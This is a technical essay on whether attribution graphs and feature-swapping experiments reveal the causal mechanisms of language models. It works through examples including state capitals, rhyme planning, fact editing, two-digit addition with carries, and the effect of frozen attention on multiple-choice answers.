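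The linear graph of Network 2 can be scored the same way. If Δ consists of (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the distance is zero and the graph is a perfect abstraction in the LIME sense. If Δ also includes (0, 0), the average distance rises to one quarter. If Δ contains only (1, 1), any model that outputs 1 there is a perfect abstraction, which is the single-prompt problem again. A local linear explanation can therefore be a valid abstraction, provided its author states the neighbourhood and makes no claims about the network's internals.

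Attribution graphs make claims about a network's interior, and a LIME score is not evidence for or against those claims. Geiger and colleagues argue that, without further grounding, methods like LIME reveal nothing meaningful about the causal structure between input and output. LIME gives the same explanation for any two models with the same behaviour, which its proponents advertise as an advantage. It would therefore give the same explanation for Network 2 and the network of Shrikumar and colleagues, although their hidden units have nothing in common. An experimenter must intervene on the hidden units to find out which of the two mechanisms a network has.

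A neighbourhood is also less clearly defined for text than for numbers. Even the closest prompt to a given one differs by at least one token, which changes the embedding by a finite amount. The slopes in a graph are most accurate at points very close to the prompt, but these points are internal states that perhaps no prompt ever produces. An interchange analysis has no translation for such states.

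Integrated gradients, due to Sundararajan and colleagues (2017), comes nearer to an interchange intervention. A plain gradient is the slope at one point. Integrated gradients instead moves a set of values in a straight line from a baseline y′ to their actual values y and averages the slope on the way. The score of the i-th value is

IG_i = (y_i − y′_i) × (average slope of the output with respect to y_i between y′ and y)

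The scores satisfy completeness, which means they add up to the difference between the output at y and the output at y′. The baseline y′ is usually zero, but the definition allows other values. Geiger and colleagues propose using the values that the same neurons take on a source input. The output at the baseline is then the output after an interchange intervention, and it equals the original output minus the sum of the scores. They add that nobody would calculate it this way in practice, since running the network once with the swapped values takes much less computation than an integral.

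In Network 1, the slope of x² rises steadily from 0 to 2 between x = 0 and x = 1, so it averages 1. The score is 1, and subtracting it from the output at 1 gives 0, the right answer for the swap. Because the transcoder fits the values at both ends, its slope must also be 1, the average slope of x². It therefore gives the right answer for the swap but the wrong effect for small changes at either end.

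As both inputs of Network 2 move together from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises during the first half of the path and stays at 1 for the second half, so each input has an average slope and a score of one half. The scores sum to 1, which correctly predicts an output of 0 after the joint swap. The linear graph uses the slope at the end of the path, which is zero. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) makes the same argument for hidden units with a smaller example. An input x of 1 is doubled to 2 and then capped at 1. The gradient of the capped value with respect to the doubled value is zero, so multiplying gradient by activation gives the doubled value no credit, even though setting it to 0 would make the output 0. Averaging the gradient along the path from 0 before multiplying gives the doubled value the full credit of 1.

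Completeness, however, applies only to the sum of the scores. Although x₁ has a score of one half, swapping x₁ alone leaves the output unchanged. Predicting that swap requires a new path from the baseline (0, 1), along which the average slope is zero. Each set of swapped variables needs its own path. For Network 3, the calculation also depends on using the right slopes. When the selection is frozen, the slope with respect to q is zero along any path, so the integral gives the same wrong answer as the frozen network.

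So for a local linear graph to support a claim about a swap, its slopes must equal the original network's average slopes between the base and source values. They do if the transcoder's slopes are accurate all the way between those values, no relevant feature crosses its threshold, and attention and normalisation stay roughly the same. The graph doesn't show whether these conditions hold, because they depend on the network's behaviour near the source values as much as near the base values.

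The edges themselves already contain a counterfactual, but a particular one. Shrikumar and colleagues observe that multiplying an activation by a slope implicitly uses zero as the reference, so A(s→t) predicts how much the target's pre-activation would fall if the source went to zero. For a swap with a second prompt, the corresponding prediction is

change in h_t = ( a_s on the source prompt − a_s on the base prompt ) · w(s→t)

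If "Statistical" replaces "Digital" in the acronym example, the existing edges can predict the effect of removing "Digital" but not the effect of adding "Statistical", whose features may be missing from the graph.

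## The capital of the state containing Dallas: swapping features between prompts

To insert a feature that is missing from a graph, an experimenter has to find it on another prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this for a question about state capitals. Their experiment is similar enough to an interchange intervention that we can compare the two step by step.

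Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate a supernode labelled "say a capital". The Texas features and "say a capital" then both promote "say Austin". The researchers conclude that the model takes both steps, although a shortcut operates alongside them.

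As a high-level model, the two-step account has one intermediate variable:

state = the state that contains the city

answer = the capital of that state

If an experimenter changes the state to California, the answer should be Sacramento, even though the prompt still mentions Dallas. This model leaves out the shortcut in which Dallas promotes Austin directly. To the extent that the shortcut exists, it will work against the swap.

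### Inhibition and the swap to California

The researchers first inhibited one supernode at a time, again setting its features to negative multiples of their original values. Inhibiting Dallas weakened the Texas features and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. As with the acronym, these results support the arrows in the diagram but don't establish that the Texas features represent which state is meant.

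The researchers drew a second graph for the same question about Oakland. It has the same layout, with California in place of Texas and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". They then inhibited the Texas cluster on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues repeated the swap with other places, including some that are not US states. Changing the answer took a stronger injection for the places that are not states. They suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into the circuit that the original prompt activates. If so, the strength required is a measure of how well a feature fits the circuit. However, it also varied because the experimenters adjusted it to each case.

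### Constrained patching

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so an experimenter has to choose the layers at which to change its output. The Anthropic researchers use a procedure they call constrained patching. They first run the prompt normally and record every MLP output, then choose a range of layers. Within that range, they replace the feature's recorded contribution with the steered one and leave the rest of each MLP output unchanged. After the last layer of the range, the original model's MLPs recompute their outputs. Attention patterns keep their values from the normal run.

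Adding the feature's vectors at every layer while the model recomputes could count the same effect twice, because a change at an early layer already alters the later MLP outputs. The feature's later vectors represent part of that change.

The choice of range determines what the experiment can test. Suppose the Texas features read from layer 5 and a "say Austin" feature reads from layer 15. If the range ends at layer 10, the original MLPs in layers 11 to 14 respond to the missing Texas signal, so the effect on "say Austin" is evidence about the original model. If the range ends at layer 18, none of the MLP outputs before "say Austin" can respond. The feature's value still falls because the stream it reads contains the altered Texas vectors, but only by the exact amount the graph's edge implies. Lindsey and colleagues call the agreement in such cases trivial.

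Beyond the range, the graph can be wrong because mechanisms missing from it may overwhelm a direct effect, or because an indirect effect it shows may not exist in the original model. The researchers therefore give most weight to the model's actual output, which in the Dallas experiment is the word "Sacramento". Experimenters can still choose the layer range freely, and in the acronym experiments the Anthropic researchers used whichever end layer suppressed the output most.

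### The swap beside an interchange intervention

| | Texas to California | Interchange intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Values inserted | Texas features at a negative multiple, California features at a strength that differs between swaps | The values from the source run |
| Layers | A chosen range, with other MLP contributions held fixed inside it | The layers that hold the aligned units, with everything after them recomputing |
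| Attention | Fixed at the base run's patterns | Recomputes |
| Donor prompts | One for each place | Every source in a chosen set |
| Fixed beforehand | The groupings, the labels and the expected answer | The alignment and the expected answer for every pair |
| Open to adjustment | Strength and layer range | Nothing, once the alignment is fixed |

The swap is a proper test in that the two-step account predicts "Sacramento" before anyone runs the experiment, and Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groupings before measuring any effects. An interchange test also requires choosing a layer, but that layer is part of the hypothesis and is the same for all pairs, so a pair that succeeds only at a different layer counts as a failure.

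The most important difference between the Dallas experiment and an interchange intervention is the values they insert. Let t be the activations of the Texas features on the Dallas prompt, and c the activations of the California features on the Oakland prompt. If each group is inactive on the other prompt, the two runs produce the joint values (t, 0) and (0, c), which an alignment map translates as "Texas" and "California". An interchange intervention inserts (0, c). The Dallas experiment inserts (−m·t, k·c), where m and k are positive numbers that the experimenter chooses.

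The alignment map has no translation for −m·t, because feature activations are never negative. It also has none for a greatly enlarged k·c, unless some input in the chosen set produces that value. An experimenter could extend the map so that every positive multiple of c means California and every negative multiple of t means "not Texas". That would be a reasonable but separate hypothesis about the model, and a swap at natural values would not test it.

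A simplified calculation shows why features that capture only part of the mechanism, as the Anthropic researchers suspect theirs do, need such strengths. Suppose that a share p of the model's information about the state passes through the labelled features. The rest passes through reconstruction errors and other features, which keep their Dallas values during the swap. If the support for Austin is 1 on the original prompt and everything adds up linearly, the support after the swap is

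Austin: (1 − p) − m·p

Sacramento: k·p

and Sacramento wins when

k + m > (1 − p) / p

A swap at natural values sets the Texas multiplier m to 0 and the California multiplier k to 1, so Sacramento scores higher than Austin only if p, the share of the information carried by the labelled features, is more than one half. If p is one fifth, Austin stays ahead by 0.8 to 0.2. Setting m to −1 and k to 4 puts Sacramento ahead by 0.8 to 0.6.

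In this calculation, any group with p above zero changes the answer at some strength. Success at a freely chosen strength is therefore evidence that the features carry some usable information about the state, while success at natural values would be evidence that they carry most of it. Real networks are not linear, and too much amplification can disrupt the output, so a successful swap is not quite guaranteed. The result should still be reported with the strength it required, because a group that requires a multiple of 2 represents the state much better than one that requires 20.

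### Two thousand swaps between states

One successful swap doesn't show how often the method works or whether swapping other features would have worked as well. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) addressed both questions using Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and a public cross-layer transcoder. They also used fixed rules to group the features, which can take an expert around two hours per prompt by hand.

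Their procedure starts from the features that account for 95 per cent of the influence in a graph. A separate language model writes four or five short probe prompts about the concepts involved, such as "A state in the United States is Texas", and the researchers measure where each feature responds. If a feature peaks on the same content word in at least 80 per cent of the probes, they name it after that word. If a feature from the seventh layer or later peaks on function words just before some content word, they label it a "say X" feature. They classify features with diffuse activity as relations, and most of the others as broader concepts. They then group features with the same role and name into a supernode.

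One feature shows why labelling needs more than one prompt. On the Dallas prompt it peaks on "is", so it might only detect that word. On the probes it peaks on "is", "the" and "as", each time just before "capital", and the rules label it "say capital". The procedure sorts 458 of the Dallas prompt's 1,182 features into eight supernodes.

To swap two states, Birardi and Paulo set the source state's features to −2 times their values and add the target state's features at 20 times their values. The source here is the state in the prompt, whereas in an interchange intervention it is the donor. Attention patterns are free to change, so the results, unlike those of the Anthropic experiments, don't depend on freezing them. They count a swap as successful if the model's continuation contains the first piece of the target answer. For example, on a prompt about Fort Wayne, swapping Indiana for Minnesota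 changed the answer from Indianapolis to Saint Paul.

Each swap has three random controls, which use the same number of features from the same layers, drawn from outside all the relevant supernodes. Another control ignores the labels and adds features in order of their influence in the graph, starting with the highest, until their total influence matches that of the labelled group. The researchers also ran the procedure on three other two-step questions, about who wrote the books with certain characters, who founded the companies that make certain products, and the first names of painters.

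| Domain | Pairs | Labelled supernodes | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The state capitals set has one city for each of the 50 states, which gives 2,450 ordered pairs of different states. The two-step account predicts a new answer for every pair, so every pair is informative. The success rate may understate the quality of the features. Swaps towards Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska mostly failed, probably because Gemma often doesn't give those capitals as its first answer even without steering.

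However, the 72.8 per cent success rate is an upper estimate of what one fixed intervention would achieve. For every pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features and counted the best. If the standard strength failed, they searched for one that worked. Most successes had strengths near 2.4 or 6.9 rather than 20. The random controls also had a strength search and counted the best of three draws, but succeeded only 0.7 per cent of the time, so the extra attempts can't explain the gap.

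The seven combinations cause a more serious problem for claims about the intermediate variable. Some include features for the target's capital, and amplifying "say Sacramento" will produce "Sacramento" whether or not the model represents California. Only the combination that swaps state features alone tests the intermediate step. Swapping all three groups was the best choice for 15 per cent of the state pairs, and the most effective features were those for the intermediate step and the answer. The 72.8 per cent therefore measures how well the labels identify features that influence the answer, and the success rate for the state variable alone could be much lower.

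In three of the four domains, the random control features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, but they almost never produced the intended new answer. A fall in the probability of "Austin" after inhibiting the Texas features is therefore weak evidence compared with the appearance of "Sacramento". Birardi and Paulo do not claim that their method identifies the model's latent variables.

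### Rhymes and the words before them

Changing the state should change one word of the answer, but changing a planned word should also change the words that lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline before the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, this affected the final word only if they intervened at the newline.

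*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* sets two conditions for calling such a representation a plan. It must cause the model to generate the planned word at some point after the next token, and to generate a context in which that word fits. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it processes "Texas", and removing that representation may prevent it from outputting "Austin" later. This would satisfy the first condition but not the second, since the model would presumably generate "is" with or without the representation.

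The experiments use five Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" and must choose "an" because the next word will be "accountant". Only the largest model got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right. Setting its planning features to zero made the correct "an" less likely. Multiplying these features by five in cases where the models had failed made it more likely, but amplifying random features didn't help. The effects were much weaker when the experimenters held all other features fixed, so the "accountant" features affect the output largely through other features, such as those for saying "a" or "an".

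For couplets, the experimenters steered the rhyme features at the end of the first line. They multiplied the original features by −3 and added the features of a randomly chosen couplet at 7 times their values. They found these strengths by manual search. In the larger models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The best model rhymed correctly about 60 per cent of the time without steering, so the effect is substantial and satisfies the first condition.

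To test the second, the experimenters removed the last word from both the steered line and the original line. The steered model completed both with the new rhyme about equally often. The words written under steering therefore led to the new rhyme no better than the original words did, and the paper finds no strong evidence that the models plan backwards from a rhyme. Recording only the final word would not have shown this.

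*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) comes closer to an interchange intervention. Jacopin tried to reproduce the newline result in seven combinations of open model, transcoder and rhyme, using models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When he chose the feature strengths freely, the intervention worked best at the last token of the prompt or the one before it, and never at the newline. The best strength ranged from 1 to 25. The injected word became probable enough to change the text in only two combinations.

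Jacopin then copied the newline's entire residual stream, instead of features, at every layer from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The model produces these values naturally, and they include anything that a group of features at the newline could carry. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap. He treats this as a limit on how far the original finding generalises, rather than as a refutation, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger than his models.

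Other experiments suggest that models differ in where they represent a coming rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the rhyme from activations at the line boundary in three model families, but when they swapped those activations, they found that only Gemma 3 27B relied on them. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that a Gemma 2 9B feature for words rhyming with "night" is also active on the newline, where steering can change the rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active on the newline, and steering there doesn't work. A label that fits a feature in one model is therefore poor evidence that another model has a causal variable at the same position.

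### Looking for a known edit

In all of these experiments, nobody knows beforehand which features ought to matter. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) instead start by changing the model with MEMIT, a method for altering individual facts in a model's weights, so that Gemma 2 2B places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They then computed attribution graphs for the same prompt before and after the edit, with the same transcoder, and compared the features.

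After the edit, features that respond to Paris and the Louvre disappeared from the graphs, and features for Rome, Roman antiquity and the papacy appeared. Many of the new features were active on the last token of "Eiffel Tower" in layers 7 to 10, which are among the layers the edit modified.

But much else changed too. Across 500 edits, new features made up 94.4 per cent of the graph after the edit. To filter them, the researchers measured how much features changed on prompts about other subjects, whose facts the edit should not have affected. Keeping only features that changed by more than this reduced the share of newly active or strengthened features to 14.0 per cent. Some of the most prominent features also recurred in about a dozen unrelated edits, probably because they respond to the editing method rather than to any particular fact.

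The researchers then used constrained patching to put the selected features into the unedited model. In a test on 24 edits, they took the top 5 per cent of the features that had appeared and chose the best strength and layer range for the group. This raised the new answer's logit by 9.98 relative to the average logit, while the same number of features chosen by influence alone raised it by 5.90. The two methods suppressed the old answer about equally, with reductions of 42.4 and 41.3, and the influence ranking did better after filtering. Comparing graphs thus helped to find features for the new fact, but an ordinary graph identified those for the old fact about as well.

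The edit also made the transcoder less accurate on prompts about the edited fact. On those prompts, the share of influence that passes from input to output entirely through features fell by about 0.3, while it hardly changed on unrelated facts. Friedman and Song attribute the drop to error nodes carrying what the transcoder can no longer represent. Comparing graphs can therefore reveal that a fact has changed but miss part of the mechanism that now produces the new answer.

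### State, city or capital?

The swaps make pure memorisation an unlikely explanation for the model's answer to the Dallas question. The prompt doesn't mention California, and the random controls in Gemma almost never led the model to the capital of a chosen state. Something in the labelled groups specifies a place, and later parts of the model can use it to produce an answer. It is harder to say whether this is a variable whose value is a state, because the city, state and capital nearly always change together in these experiments.

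If Houston is the donor, the two-step account predicts that the answer will remain Austin, because the state is still Texas. San Diego and Oakland should also be interchangeable as donors, since both are in California. Swaps between Dallas and Oakland can't test either prediction, and the supposed state features could pass all of them even if they identified the city. The 2,450 swaps in Gemma can't distinguish state features from city features either, because they use only one city per state.

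The California features might encode the capital rather than the state. If they only promoted "Sacramento", they would still give the right result on every question about capitals. The inhibition experiments are some evidence against this in Haiku, because the model stopped naming capitals when the researchers inhibited "say a capital". A more direct test would insert the same features into a question about the governor of the state containing Dallas. The model should name the governor of California if the features represent the state, while an answer of "Sacramento" would suggest that they represent the capital.

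## Adding 36 and 59: turning a graph into an algorithm that can fail

Unlike a question about state capitals, an addition problem lets an experimenter easily change one property of the answer without changing the others. Many other problems have a sum with the same last digit as 36 + 59 or about the same size, but not both. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Their graph describes the calculation well enough for a reader to write down an algorithm, but more than one algorithm fits the graph.

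### Three paths to 95

The graph starts with features on the two numbers, some for a number's last digit, some for the exact number and some for its rough size. Three main paths lead from these features to the answer. One path handles only the ones digits: features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The other two paths estimate the size of the sum, one at low and one at moderate precision, and activate features for sums near 92. Near the output, "ends in 5" and "near 92" together activate features for sums whose last two digits are 95.

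The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like one entry in a table of single-digit sums, so the researchers call it a lookup-table feature. Such features are necessary because a neuron or transcoder feature only applies a threshold to a sum of inputs. If a feature receives p(a) from the first number and q(b) from the second, its pre-activation is h(a, b) = p(a) + q(b), apart from a constant, and therefore

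h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to exceed its threshold on both problems on the left, but then it would also exceed that threshold on at least one of the problems on the right, which add up to 4 and 6. So no feature can detect a particular sum directly from the two numbers. A lookup-table feature can detect one combination of digits, and a later feature for "the sum ends in 5" can combine the lookup-table features for the ten combinations that produce a 5.

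### What the inhibition experiments leave open

The researchers again set one supernode at a time to the negative of its original value. Inhibiting the ones-digit features of either number suppressed the whole ones-digit path and left the features for sums near 92 mostly intact. Inhibiting the rough-size features suppressed the features for sums near 92 and left the ones-digit path mostly intact. These results are good evidence that the ones digit and the rough size take separate routes through the model.

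The answers are harder to interpret. With "ends in 6" suppressed, Haiku answered 98. The 9 is the original tens digit and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the remaining digit to itself. But with "ends in 9" suppressed it answered 91, and 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers. A negative value of "ends in 6" doesn't represent any other digit, so an algorithm for addition can't be used to predict the result of either experiment.

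When the researchers steered the lookup-table features negatively, Haiku's output probabilities spread over a range of about five numbers. Without the ones digit, the remaining paths apparently still determine the sum fairly closely. But if the range is centred on 92, it runs from 90 to 94, all of which have the same tens digit. The experiment therefore can't show whether the size paths supply a tens digit or an estimate of the whole sum.

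### Two algorithms that fit the graph

Suppose algorithm A takes the tens digit, 9, from the size paths' estimate of 92 and the ones digit, 5, from the other path. Algorithm B instead picks the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92, which is 95 rather than 85. Both algorithms use the same inputs and the same arrows, and both give 95.

An interchange intervention on the ones digit of the first number can tell them apart. It would take the features for the last digit of 30 from the source run, 30 + 59, and use them to replace the "ends in 6" features in the run on 36 + 59, leaving the rough-size features unchanged. The table shows worked predictions, not reported results, for each algorithm if the estimate remains 92.

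| New ones digit of the first number | Ones digit of the sum | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (no change) | 5 | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 1 | 91 | 91 |
| 0 | 9 | 99 | 89 |
| 9 | 8 | 98 | 88 |

A swap to 2 would confirm that the ones-digit features do what their label implies, but both algorithms would pass. Only the digits 0 and 9 clearly separate them. For 8, the sum should end in 7, and B has a tie between 87 and 97. An experimenter who chose a donor at random would probably learn nothing about which algorithm the model uses.

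Inhibiting "ends in 6" produced the answer 98, which matches A's prediction for a swap to 9. This would count against B if the inhibition had turned the 6 into a 9, but the answer of 91 in the companion experiment gives little reason to think it did. B's predictions also depend on the exact estimate, and "near 92" is only a label for a group of features. If the estimate were 94, B would predict 98 for the swap to 9 and would be tied between 89 and 99 for the swap to 0.

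The features for the exact number 36 also complicate the swap, because they depend on both its last digit and its size. If the experimenter leaves them unchanged, they may still supply the old digit. The experimenter has to decide beforehand whether they belong to the ones-digit variable, and if the swap fails, the error could lie in that decision rather than in both algorithms.

### Ten thousand problems

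If both numbers run from 0 to 99, there are 10,000 problems, each with a known answer and known values for every variable in A and B. The prompts share one template, so each position in one problem corresponds to the same position in the others. An experimenter could insert each of the ten possible ones digits into every problem, for a total of 100,000 swaps. In 90,000 of them the digit changes, and the last digit of the answer should change with it. An experimenter could also take the same digit from several donors, such as 30 and 70. The features for the last digit should have the same effect whichever donor they come from, and if they don't, they represent more than the digit.

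Ameisen and colleagues did not run these swaps, but they did measure their features on all 10,000 problems. An operand plot shows a feature's activation for every pair of numbers, with one number on each axis. Diagonal lines mean the feature depends on the sum, and a grid means it depends on the last digits of the inputs. The plot completely describes when the feature is active on these problems, whereas a label is usually based on a sample of text.

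The researchers corrected several labels using operand plots. From text examples alone, they had labeled one feature as detecting sums ending in 5, when it was a lookup-table feature for operands ending in 6 and 9. The two are easy to confuse because both would be active on 36 + 59, but only the sum feature would be active on 27 + 68, which also gives 95. In an operand plot, the lookup-table feature appears as 100 separate points and the sum feature as parallel diagonals. The researchers ask how much worse such mistakes must be for features with no exact definition, such as the many varieties of refusal.

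Haiku answers all 10,000 problems correctly, according to the same paper, so Algorithm A remains possible only if the size paths always produce the right tens digit. That requires more precision than the label "near 92" suggests. If the estimate were always three too low, as 92 is for 95, A would get every sum ending in 0, 1 or 2 wrong, which is 3,000 problems. For example, it would estimate 89 for 36 + 56 and answer 82 instead of 92. B would get all 10,000 right, because it needs only an estimate less than five away from the correct sum.

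Operand plots can't distinguish A from B, however many problems they cover. In every real problem, the ones digit and the size come from the same two numbers, so A and B give the same answer on all 10,000 problems if A's tens digits are accurate and B's estimates are accurate enough. Their answers differ only when an intervention combines the ones digit of one problem with the size of another.

### Weights that apply to every prompt

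The weight w(s→t) behind each edge has a part that runs through attention heads and changes with the prompt, and a part that goes straight up the residual stream and is the same on every prompt. The Anthropic researchers call the fixed part a virtual weight, V(s→t), and use it to study connections across prompts. Virtual weights are hard to interpret on the full set of features because millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. In the 18-layer model, this was true of a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile.

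One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = V(s→t) · E[a_s · a_t] / E[a_t]

where E is an average over many tokens of text. This removes many unrelated connections, but it can also remove a real one. A feature that reliably suppresses another will rarely be active at the same time, so the adjustment hides its influence. An interchange intervention may also bring together features that never coincide in ordinary text, and then a weight that the adjustment discarded can affect the result.

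For addition, the researchers restricted the analysis to features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems. Most of the connections then made sense. Features for particular numbers feed lookup-table features, which feed features for the sum. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the combinations 7 + 8 and 6 + 9. This supports the claim that the same kind of ones-digit path operates on other problems, which the graph for 36 + 59 could not support alone.

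The weights from features to output tokens contain some evidence for both A and B. Low-precision features promote a range of numbers that matches their inputs, as B requires. Another feature promotes numbers that begin with 9, which is closer to A. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers. The researchers relate this to earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues, who described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", several partial rules that together produce the right answer.

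A simple calculation shows what such a combination could do. Suppose that the ones-digit path always determines the last digit, and that each candidate number n with this last digit gets the score

score(n) = v · [n is between 90 and 99] − w · |n − 92|

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. B is the case v = 0, and A is the case in which v is much larger than w. For the swap to 0, the number 99 scores v − 7w and 89 scores −3w, so the model outputs 99 only if v is greater than 4w. For the swap to 9, it outputs 98 rather than 88 if v is greater than 2w. If v lies between 2w and 4w, it outputs 89 for one swap and 98 for the other, and neither A nor B is right about both.

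### Adding with a carry

The method taught in school would give the same two outputs. It adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if they make ten or more, and adds the carry to the tens digits. Changing 36 to 30 gives 30 + 59 = 89, and changing it to 39 gives 39 + 59 = 98. When v is between 2w and 4w, the combined heuristics agree with the school method for all ten digits, so testing every possible donor on this one problem would not distinguish a model that carries from one that doesn't.

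A different base problem would distinguish the school method from A, B and their combinations. If the first number's ones digit in 30 + 59 = 89 is changed to 9, the school method gives 98, because 9 + 9 produces a carry. The others give 88, since the size features still indicate a sum of about 89. Across all 100,000 swaps, the school method and a version of A that always gets the original tens digit right would disagree 33,000 times, whenever the new digit creates or removes a carry. If the model used the school method, this version of A would still score 67 per cent.

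Several groups have tested whether language models carry, though not with the features in Haiku's graph. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) uses a design very close to the swap above. The experimenters identified groups of MLP neurons for each digit position and copied the units group from one problem into another, choosing cases where the new digit creates a carry. In their example, an output of 572 combines the original hundreds and tens digits with the new units digit, as A would, while 582 means the carry reached the tens digit. They made the same comparison for the tens group, with 528 and 628 as the possible outputs. The paper treats the results as further evidence for circuits specific to digit positions.

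*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes the school method as a causal model and uses interchange interventions to look for its carry variable. The interventions seemed to find the carry at the last token in the middle layers, but the paper concludes that they had probably found the tens digit of the answer instead, because the two correlated perfectly in the pairs of problems used for this test. The California features had the same problem, since the state and its capital always changed together.

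Other pairs separate the two variables. With 27 + 64 = 91 as the base and 18 + 11 = 29 as the source, replacing the carry should give 81, while replacing the tens digit of the answer should give 21. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to illustrate the researchers' own test on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that solves over 99 per cent of two-digit additions. They trained alignment maps on 34,400 pairs and tested them on 1,000 others. Maps that only rotate the model's activations could not align the carry. When the researchers also allowed a linear transformation of two of the rotated coordinates, swapping one coordinate changed the tens digit as the school method predicts, most reliably at layer 20.

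High accuracy on new pairs is weak evidence here that the model uses a carry worth 10, although it would normally count as finding the carry. The researchers then trained the same kind of map to make the supposed carry worth each amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10. Accuracy was at least 96.6 per cent for every amount, even though no sensible method of addition has a carry worth 3, for example.

They also removed the two dimensions they had found with the map. Accuracy on ordinary addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. They attribute this to the map linking two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes problems with a carry from those without, and another that changes the answer when an experimenter moves along it. They acknowledge that other parts of the model might compensate for the removal, and that a carry could exist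 in a form their maps can't express.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports two other interventions, one using a learned carry subspace of several dimensions and the other copying short stretches of the residual stream between runs. Neither supported a simple causal account of the carry. The paper notes that the network could still contain information about the carry.

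The experiment on Llama suggests checking whether Haiku's features were chosen to make the swap succeed and whether the model needs them. Transcoder training rewards accurate, sparse reconstruction, so it doesn't directly select features that pass the swap test, although Sutter and colleagues speculate that similar training could also merge two unrelated directions into one feature. As for whether the model needs the features, inhibiting Haiku's ones-digit features changed its answer, but the inhibition set them to negative values. Setting them to zero on all 10,000 problems would be closer to the removal in Llama, and a large drop in accuracy would be evidence that Haiku relies on them to add.

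## Induction and multiple-choice questions: what frozen attention leaves out

The addition prompts all follow one template, so attention probably carries the two numbers to the equals sign in much the same way each time. On other prompts, the difficult part is selecting the earlier token that holds the answer, and an attribution graph doesn't explain that selection because it is built with attention patterns held fixed. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this makes their graphs essentially useless, and they describe two.

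### Graphs that skip the selection

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This is an example of induction, in which a model repeats whatever followed the current word earlier in the text. The attribution graph has direct edges from features on the first "Sally" to features for saying "Sally" and to the output, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that token. Earlier work explained induction in small models made only of attention layers, where a head attends to "Sally" because the word before it matches the current word. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could be considered a step backward by comparison.

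The other prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". In the graph, the answer comes from the letter itself and from a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". The graph shows that the model copied the letter of the second option, but not how it recognised 1945 as correct. Through further investigation by hand, the researchers found three features that appear to be active on the correct option of multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed them to be crucial to the answer.

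A high-level model of the task needs two variables:

choice = the option that answers the question

answer = the letter of that option

The graph describes the second step and holds the result of the first constant, because the choice is stored in the attention weights from the last token to the options. If an experimenter relabels the second option "X", a model with these frozen weights should correctly answer "X". But if the experimenter swaps in the choice from a run where the third option is correct, the frozen model still answers "B". This is the same failure as in the selector network with three inputs, but it occurs in a real language model.

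### Why the validating experiments miss the error

An attention head's output at one position is a sum of vectors v_j from the positions it attends to, each multiplied by an attention weight α_j. An intervention can change both:

change in output = Σ α_j · (change in v_j) + Σ (change in α_j) · (new v_j)

The edges of an attribution graph include only the first sum. When Ameisen and colleagues test a graph on the original model, they hold attention at its stored values, which removes the second sum from the experiment as well. The prediction and the measurement both omit the second sum, so its size does not affect how closely they agree.

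Suppose a head gives the three options scores of 0, 3 and 0, and the 3 comes from the "correct answer" features on the second option, 1945. The softmax function, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1, gives that option a weight of 0.91 and the others 0.045 each. Moving the features to the third option, 1865, changes the scores to 0, 0 and 3, so the third option gets 0.91 and the model should answer "C". With frozen attention, the second option keeps its weight of 0.91 and the model answers "B". The graph also predicts "B", so the experiment would confirm the graph even though it is wrong about how the real model responds to this intervention.

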